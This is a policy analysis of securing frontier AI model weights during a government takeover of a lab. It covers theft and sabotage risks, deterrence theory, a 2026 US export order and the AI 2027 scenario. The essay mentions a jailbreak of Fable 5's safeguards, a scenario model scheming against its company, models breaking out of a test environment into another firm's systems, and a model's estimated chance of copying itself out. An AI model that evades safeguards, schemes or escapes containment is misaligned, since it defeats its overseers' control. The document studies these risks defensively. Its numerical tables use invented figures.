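The expected shift has to exceed 67 percentage points if a war would destroy 40% of what is at stake, but only 11 points if it would destroy 10%.

A state loses far less by stealing a model than by fighting a war. If its expected losses from a theft, including any retaliation, came to 2% of what is at stake, a shift in power of slightly more than 2 percentage points would justify the attempt. This stretches Powell's model, which assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, because both states can keep competing after a theft. But it suggests that a handover far too small to start a war could still prompt a major theft or act of sabotage.

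A thief wants the newest finished model, so would probably strike shortly before the weights move into their new enclave. A saboteur may prefer the construction period, when contractors come and go and it is easier to hide a device in a wall.

A government would find it difficult to discourage both by advertising how secure the new site is. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 suggests why. Japan's leaders knew that their forces were better than Russia thought, but the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, a lab that described its alarms in detail would help attackers evade them.

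None of this makes an attack inevitable. Fearon thinks preventive motives probably lead to war only in combination with other causes. But espionage requires less incentive, because states already spy on one another all the time. An announcement would therefore be more likely to increase their spying than to start it.

Another option under the theory is to make the shift smaller or slower. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, and that European powers used to let rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A government could take over a lab in stages or offer other countries some of the benefits. A staged handover might calm a rival's leaders, but it leaves the weights exposed to their spies for longer.

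### What an early announcement could cost

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a lab needs 18 months of hardening and has a 3% chance of having its weights stolen each month. If the months are independent, the chance of a theft before the work ends is 1 − 0.97^18, or about 42%. If an announcement on the first day doubles the monthly chance to 6%, the chance of a theft before the work ends rises to about 67%.

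The table adds some other plans, on the assumption that quick measures, such as removing unnecessary access, take three months and then cut the monthly chance by a third.

| Plan | Chance of a theft within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Announce at the start | 67% |
| Announce after 12 months | 52% |
| Finish the quick measures, then announce | 51% |
| Announce when the hardening is complete | 42% |
| Finish the quick measures, and announce when all the hardening is complete | 33% |

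In this example, three months of quick work before the announcement does about as much good as keeping quiet for a year, and keeping quiet for three months is much more realistic.

An early announcement also has advantages, because legislators can debate the funding openly and builders can work without cover stories. This openness could offset the added danger if it sped up the hardening, but in the example it would have to cut the work from 18 months to less than nine. That seems unlikely because buildings and chips take the longest.

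The doubling is the most doubtful assumption. If China's intelligence services are already doing everything they can against the labs, an announcement would raise the monthly chance very little. If they have treated a lab as one target among a hundred, the monthly chance could more than double.

### Whether secrecy would help

A project of this size is hard to hide, even if nothing is announced until the new site is ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that satellites would easily spot a desert compound built for a national AI project.

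Scher and Thiergart are less sure that outsiders can find every secret data centre, partly because many smaller sites may be able to train a model together. They would rather track the chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. A project at SL5 would have trouble hiding across many small sites, since the limits on data leaving each enclave may rule out training that way. It would need a large site and a large order of chips, and a rival could notice either.

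Recruitment would reveal more, because hundreds of engineers would apply for clearances at about the same time and some would tell their families why. Staff would also discuss the plan at work, and Hendrycks and colleagues think one unpublished flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, is enough to spy on projects at most AI companies.

Secrecy causes problems even when it succeeds. Allies can't prepare their own sites for a joint project they haven't heard about, and they may trust the leading country less when they find out. A legislature that learns of the plan late may refuse to pay for it. Employees who learn from the news that they have a new employer are more likely to leave. A lab with public shareholders may also be legally required to disclose a change of control.

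Secrecy could also alarm the rival it was meant to deceive. A state that discovers a hidden project will wonder why anyone hid it and will probably not believe any reassurance.

A government can more plausibly keep the details secret. Everyone may know that it is building a secure data centre, but not which model will go there or in which week. It can brief a few legislators and allied officials in confidence, and tell the lab's staff shortly before the public. The details only have to stay secret for weeks or months.

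### A project that rivals can't reach

Hardening a lab could itself provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, because a rival that built a superintelligence could use it to dictate terms to everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it expects the others to disable its project before it is complete.

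The attacks escalate. A state starts by spying on a project's staff and offices. It may then steal weights. It may also tamper with training or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody is sure why. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could escape sabotage by building underground. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Saboteurs could still attack the site during construction.

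This standoff depends on every project staying vulnerable, which is a problem for a government that wants to harden a lab. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could protect itself might be more willing to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding about fortified data centres, and they warn that even rumours of hardening could frighten a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state which hardened its project and rejected all demands for transparency would confirm its hostile intentions.

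Hendrycks and colleagues also think it implausible that labs could keep out the most capable states. They argue that doing so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers. At most US AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, because they think a public leak of a dangerous model could be much worse than a theft by a superpower. But every state that steals a model becomes another place from which it can leak.

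Under SL5, a weight enclave would still need outside power and cooling, and a missile could still destroy it. A lab could therefore stop rivals from copying its weights while remaining open to the ladder's cruder attacks. But SL5 would also shut out the spies who tell a rival what the project is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

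Giving rivals such as Russia another way to learn what they most need to know is a better way to reassure them than leaving the weights easy to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart describe simpler methods, such as counting chips, installing cameras and interviewing staff. They also propose limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, so that outsiders know the group isn't part of a larger training run. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already requires a limit on data leaving an enclave. Inspectors could check the equipment at the enclave's boundary without seeing any weights, although this wouldn't tell them what the chips inside were training.

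Critics doubt that the standoff would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. If so, a handover announcement would be one of the few signals a rival could see clearly, and the rival might read too much into it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, regard threats of sabotage as coercive and worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat may not deter states from continuing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months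 apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce the danger. Even a state that ignored the threats of sabotage would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. They also argue that fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that sabotage would stop a determined state.

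Other researchers reach nearly the opposite conclusion about hardening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A state has less reason to attack a project that would soon recover. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

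The two sides disagree mainly about whether a rival that can't disable a project will give up or try something worse. Nobody has good evidence on this, because no state has yet faced a frontier lab at SL5. A government can prepare for both possibilities by protecting the weights thoroughly, leaving the data centre above ground and offering inspections when it announces the handover.

### A proposed order of steps

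The order below is a proposal, based on these arguments, for transferring a lab's whole training programme. It is not an established procedure. Before the announcement, the lab should complete the measures that take weeks or a few months. SL5 takes too long and requires too much visible construction to finish by then, but it should be in place before the receiver takes custody of the weights.

| When | Condition | How to verify it | Who could waive it |
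|---|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | An inventory of every copy of the weights | Two teams search separately, and an inspector hides decoy files | The lab's chief executive and a government security official, for listed systems only |
| Before any announcement | Fewer people with access | Compare the access list with the logs and try the cancelled accounts | The same two people, for named staff and a fixed period |
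| Before any announcement | No transfers of weights between sites | An outside reviewer checks the records at every exit | The same two people, one transfer at a time |
| Before execution | A receiving site at SL5, tested by independent attackers | Both parties and an outside inspector get the full results | The head of government, in writing, after telling the legislature |
| Before execution | A vetted core team | Check the clearances, then have the team run a test model alone | The head of government, for named people under escort |
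| Before execution | One named person responsible for security | Hold an unannounced shutdown drill at night | Nobody |

The inventory comes first because a lab can't guard or freeze copies of its models that it has forgotten. It should include backups and training checkpoints. An inspector can test how thorough the search was by hiding decoy files beforehand. If the teams find eight of ten decoys, they may have missed about a fifth of the real copies too, though ten decoys give only a rough estimate.

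These early steps are ordinary security measures, and a lab can explain them that way without revealing the plan. If the plan leaks, the lab should freeze transfers that day and treat the leak as the announcement. President Trump has talked about taking stakes in the leading labs, so they have little reason to wait for a formal decision to start.

As another quick measure, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies declare, truthfully or not, that they have hidden back doors in their weights. Thieves might then hesitate to use what they stole. In a handover, however, the new owner would have the same worry, and the lab would find it hard to prove it had been bluffing.

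The announcement should name the person responsible and list the conditions for the handover, such as the site having passed its tests. It should not give a date, because a thief would learn more from a date than from the conditions.

The attackers who test the site should not belong to the agency that is waiting to receive the model, because that agency has an interest in the site passing. The test can reveal weaknesses, but passing it doesn't prove that the site is secure. If each independent attempt had a 14% chance of success, 20 attempts would still all fail about one time in 20. Inspectors therefore also have to check the building and equipment against the standard.

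Vetting the core team could take about nine months at the recent industry average, so a lab should submit the applications as early as it can. If the lab already does classified work, a few dozen more applications will attract little attention.

The shutdown drill tests whether the person named as responsible for disconnecting a machine can actually do so. At 3 a.m., an inspector reports a suspicious login and measures how long that person takes to disconnect the machine. The condition isn't met if they have to consult lawyers first.

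Waivers need the same care as exports of weights, which the SL5 draft requires two people to approve. The official who most wants the handover shouldn't be able to waive a condition alone. Each waiver should have an end date and specify the emergency protection that replaces the waived condition. A president can usually rewrite an executive order, so Congress would have to put the conditions into law to bind the president.

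If a government takes only the power to give orders and the weights stay where they are, the three early conditions and the named person are probably enough at first. The lab should still work towards SL5, because rivals may now consider it a more important target.

Some work can follow the handover. The remaining staff can get their clearances while the core team runs the model. Tamper-resistant chips can come later if the head of government accepts ordinary ones, protected by strict guards and searches, for a fixed period. Partners from other countries can join once their own sites have passed the same tests. The outside inspector should check these items against published deadlines, and the receiver should get no newer models while any item is overdue.

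The lab should erase its old copies only after the receiver has run the transferred model and confirmed that it gives the same answers as the original on a fixed set of questions. Two witnesses, one from each side, can then watch the lab erase every copy on the inventory and destroy the keys. The old site needs its full guard until the witnesses have signed for the last copy, and the named person is responsible for both sites until then.

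## What happens if the handover comes first

A president who believed a rival was close to superintelligence might not wait for a tested site and a cleared team. If the government took over a lab next month, with both the lab and the receiving site at about SL3, some problems would be obvious within minutes, while others might stay hidden for years.

### How an early handover fails

The copying could hide a theft. With a deadline and no enclave at the other end, engineers would lift the limit on outgoing data and put copies on temporary storage. The people watching the network would see dozens of large approved transfers that week, so a theft would look like part of the move. The lab might find out months later or never. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a poll in which ten workshop participants gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a state's theft of frontier weights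 within a month.

If somebody noticed during the copying, they could cut the connection, and a thief with half the file probably couldn't run the model. Once the thief had the whole file, the lab could protect only its next model, by finding out how the thief got in and replacing every key and password.

Tampering would probably take longer to detect. A receiver in a hurry would accept the lab's machines, code and model as they were. If an intruder had altered the firmware or planted hidden behaviour in the model, the receiver might then connect the compromised machines or model to classified networks that the intruder could not have reached from the lab.

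The tampering might go unnoticed until something triggered the model's hidden behaviour, perhaps years later. The receiver could still replace the machines and retrain the model from the last checkpoint it trusted. It would lose about two months of training if investigators could date the tampering to the end of the fourth month of a six-month run, but it would have to start again if they couldn't date it.

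A government that merged several labs at one site would also give saboteurs a single target. If they disabled one of five separate labs, the other four could carry on, but a successful attack on a merged site would stop all the work. The danger is greatest if the government closes the old sites to free their guards before the new one has backup power and cooling.

An explosion at a substation would be obvious immediately, but a subtle bug might pass for an ordinary engineering problem. Dean expects that a persistent bug could hold up a rival's research for weeks or months. An offline backup would save the model weights in either case, though it would need to be guarded. Replacing damaged equipment could still take most of a year.

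The loss of experienced staff could do similar damage without any attack. Suppose a lab's defences have twelve parts, two different engineers understand each part, and every engineer has a 20% chance of leaving. The chance that at least one part loses both its engineers is

1 − (1 − 0.2²)^12 = 39%

With three engineers for each part, it would be only 9%. The government would see the resignations on the first day, but it might not learn which ones mattered until an alarm went off that nobody could interpret. This is probably the easiest failure to repair, because the government could hire former staff as advisers if they were willing.

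Officials who feared all of this might lock the lab down too hard. They could bar everyone without a clearance, cut the outside connections and freeze experiments. This would also stop safety work, because safety researchers need the weights to study a model's internals and outside evaluators need access to the model. The halt would be obvious immediately, but the harm would come later, if officials kept using the model and it did something that testing would have caught. Resuming the research wouldn't undo that harm.

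### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has already imposed a short, partial lockdown of this kind. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

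Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an official's claim that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The Commerce Department's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

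On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June and that customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

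Anthropic made concessions to get there. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It did this even though its tests showed that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing and substantial computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed hands-off, which helped reduce friction. These concessions gave the government more influence over the lab than it had in May, without giving it custody of anything.

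The legal basis was shaky. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown identifies two powers behind the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the Export Administration Regulations let Commerce require a licence when something might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

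Both uses were new. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. A government that relied on the same powers for a longer intervention would have to expect a court to stop it partway through.

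The order shows how little notice a government may give. Nobody had time to prepare, including foreign intelligence services. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. An ally that had built its cyber defences around one of these models would have had to replace it over a weekend.

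The ban on foreign staff also came at a bad time, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks while the company was trying to fix the safeguards that had caused the trouble. The number of them who worked on safeguards isn't public. The exemption of 26 June didn't mention Fable 5. Because the two products share a model, that omission would have been awkward for anyone repairing Fable 5.

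But the order is a poor test of a full handover, because custody of the weights did not change. Nobody had to copy the weights under time pressure or learn to run somebody else's model, and there was no change of employer that might have made staff resign. The government was worried about what customers could do with the models. There is no public evidence on whether spies tried harder to steal the weights during those 18 days.

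The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. The official presumably meant urgent repairs to government systems that the model might help someone attack. No government can reach SL5 in a few weeks, so the official was probably not stating the rule that hardening must come first.

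### The theft in *AI 2027*

There is no public case of a state stealing weights from a frontier lab, so the theft can only be studied through scenarios. The most detailed is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an invented American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, even if particular details were unlikely. The scenario is useful for seeing how one event could lead to another, but it isn't evidence that any of them will happen.

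In early 2026, OpenBrain is at SL2. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year, but Chinese spies have already been inside the company for years. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's research. The president decides against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements to a defence contract. China then steals the weights. An AI system monitoring the network spots the transfer too late to prevent it.

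The White House responds in stages:

- It adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage.
- In May, it requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers.
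- One spy, who isn't a Chinese national, survives the clearances. The government catches this person in August by wiretapping employees, and it also orders tighter limits on internet connections.

The theft in *AI 2027* happens while the company is still in private hands, so it doesn't result from an early handover, and someone could reasonably read the story as a warning against waiting. But the dismissals are a good example of a lockdown that damages safety work. By September, OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, that is willing to scheme against the company. *AI 2027* attributes this to the model's training rather than to the dismissals, but a company in that position would badly want its sceptical employees back.

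Dean, another co-author, sets out the security assumptions in the supplement. He defines each security level for model weights as a 95% chance of stopping an operation at the matching level from stealing them in under two months, which is more precise than RAND's wording. He puts OpenBrain at level 3 in December 2026, level 4 in August 2027 and level 5 in December 2027.

The result depends heavily on a few of these assumptions, including that the government learns of the theft almost immediately. Dean raised the workshop's 47% slightly to arrive at this assumption. If nobody had noticed the theft, the White House would have had no reason to send in its own staff, and China could have stolen the next model too.

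The story also has OpenBrain going from security level 3 to level 5 in about a year. Workshop participants gave only a 33% chance that the government, after discovering the theft of a model with strong hacking skills, would bring security to level 5 within six months, and Dean settled on twelve months. In an earlier poll of 27 people, 15 disagreed that six months would be enough, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. A year is plausible in the story because AI systems with superhuman hacking skills do much of the work. On today's schedules for buildings and chips, level 5 would be reached in June 2029 at the earliest. If the monthly risk of another theft were 3%, the chance of losing a second model would be about 26% over the ten months from the theft to December 2027, but 57% if the hardening lasted until June 2029.

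The story also has China steal the weights only once. Dean's own figures suggest a second theft would be easier by December 2027. He expects the leading model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April to 5 by then, and a smaller file takes less time to copy out under the same bandwidth limit.

Dean's forecast of level 3 for December 2026 was quite close. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level, although its sources may have been using a looser definition than his. The main scenario was a little optimistic in putting its lab at level 3 by mid-2026. Dean also expected serious government pressure on a lab only after a theft, but the real government barred foreign staff from two models in June 2026, when there had been no theft. That was eleven months before OpenBrain sidelines non-Americans in the scenario. No lab has yet shown signs of moving from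 level 3 to level 5 in a year.

### Taking authority and leaving the weights

In the OpenBrain scenario, the government gradually takes more control over the company and tightens security around the machines that already hold the weights, without ever moving the weights to a government site. In a real emergency, a government could do the same deliberately, before a theft.

The handover would begin with an order giving a named official authority over the lab's most capable model and immediately banning new copies. The order would also have to cover the companies that host the lab's models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and that, as he understands it, government use of them also runs on Amazon's hardware. Leaving the weights "in place" may therefore mean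 leaving copies at several sites, some of which the lab doesn't own. The official could have the lab shut down the copies it doesn't need.

Over the next few days, the lab would cut outside connections and remove access from everyone whose work didn't require it. Access should depend on people's tasks rather than their nationality. The lab's security chief can prepare a list of the people the defences depend on, so that the lab doesn't lose them and then spend two weeks negotiating their return. A foreign engineer on that list could keep working under supervision, and so could the people who test the model for dangerous behaviour. Officials who lacked the clearances or skills to supervise them would have to borrow someone who had both.

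The government would also limit how the model is used. It might allow safety tests and fixing software flaws, but not public access. It might also forbid training a stronger successor, because each new checkpoint would be another thing to steal. Older models could stay online, as Anthropic's did in June, so customers and allies wouldn't lose all access at once.

The hardening would then start, in the same order as for a planned handover, and the weights would move only after a new site had passed its tests.

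This plan has two serious weaknesses. The weights might stay at SL3 or SL4 for years, better protected but still within reach of a top-priority operation. Officials may also want to keep their emergency powers. If the order expired after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it, officials would at least have to explain why it was still necessary. The order would also need a firmer legal basis than the June letter had. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, so a lab might not oppose such a law.

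### Fallback, delay and full transfer

Whether this fallback is better than postponing the handover or going through with it depends on what the government thinks is happening.

| If officials believe that | Fallback | Postponing | Full transfer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival already has the weights | Best, with defenders allowed to use the model | Acceptable if the lab hunts for intruders | May bring the intruder along |
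| A theft is likely within months | Best if the lab won't act by itself | Best if the lab cuts access quietly | Usually worst |
| The lab itself is the danger | Works against carelessness, less well against defiance | Worst | Makes sense only for weights kept offline |

If a rival has already stolen the weights, keeping the model away from everyone else achieves little. Hospitals and power companies could not use it to find flaws in their own software while the rival used it to attack them. The cybersecurity specialists Stamos organised made a related argument in June when they urged the government to lift the ban because other available models could do the same things. The fallback is still useful for finding the intruder and protecting the next model, but the limits on defensive use should end.

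Officials will rarely be certain. Suppose they start with a 30% suspicion of a past theft, and a real one would have a 47% chance of coming to light within a month of searching. After a month without any sign of one, the suspicion should fall to

0.3 × 0.53 / (0.3 × 0.53 + 0.7) = 19%

That is lower, but it is too high to connect the lab's machines to a classified network.

When a theft is likely but hasn't happened yet, the fallback has to reduce the risk by more than the publicity increases it. If attackers become m times as dangerous once the government steps in, and the emergency measures remove a share r of the risk, the government gains when

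m × (1 − r) < 1

If the danger rises by half, the measures have to remove more than a third of it. Here are some invented figures for a lab with a 10% chance of theft each month:

| Plan | Monthly risk | Chance of a theft in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone and change nothing | 10% | 47% |
| Postpone while the lab quietly halves the risk | 5% | 26% |
| Fallback: danger up by half, then halved by the measures | 7.5% | 37% |
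| Full transfer that doubles the risk during the move | 20% | 74% |

Quiet postponement is the best option in this example, so a government that trusts the lab should choose it. The fallback is for cases where the lab refuses or is too slow, or where the threat has already become public. A full transfer could still be the best choice for a single finished model if a much more secure site were ready, because the move might take only a day and the lab could then erase its copies.

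A dangerous lab is a different case, because theft may not be the main problem. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. The fallback suits that kind of carelessness, because an official with authority over the model could forbid such tests until the lab had proved that its isolation worked, and the engineers who know the systems would still be there to prove it.

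It would work badly against executives who meant to defy the order. They could hide a copy, or run the model at night and alter the logs. The government would then have to seize the machines and keys, switch the model off and store the weights offline under guard. If it went further and ran the model at a new site, the people responsible for containing the model would understand the problem less well than the lab did. Even an SL5 site might not contain it. Dean gives OpenBrain's best model a 30% chance of being able to copy itself out of the company's data centres in December 2027, the month he expects OpenBrain to reach SL5.
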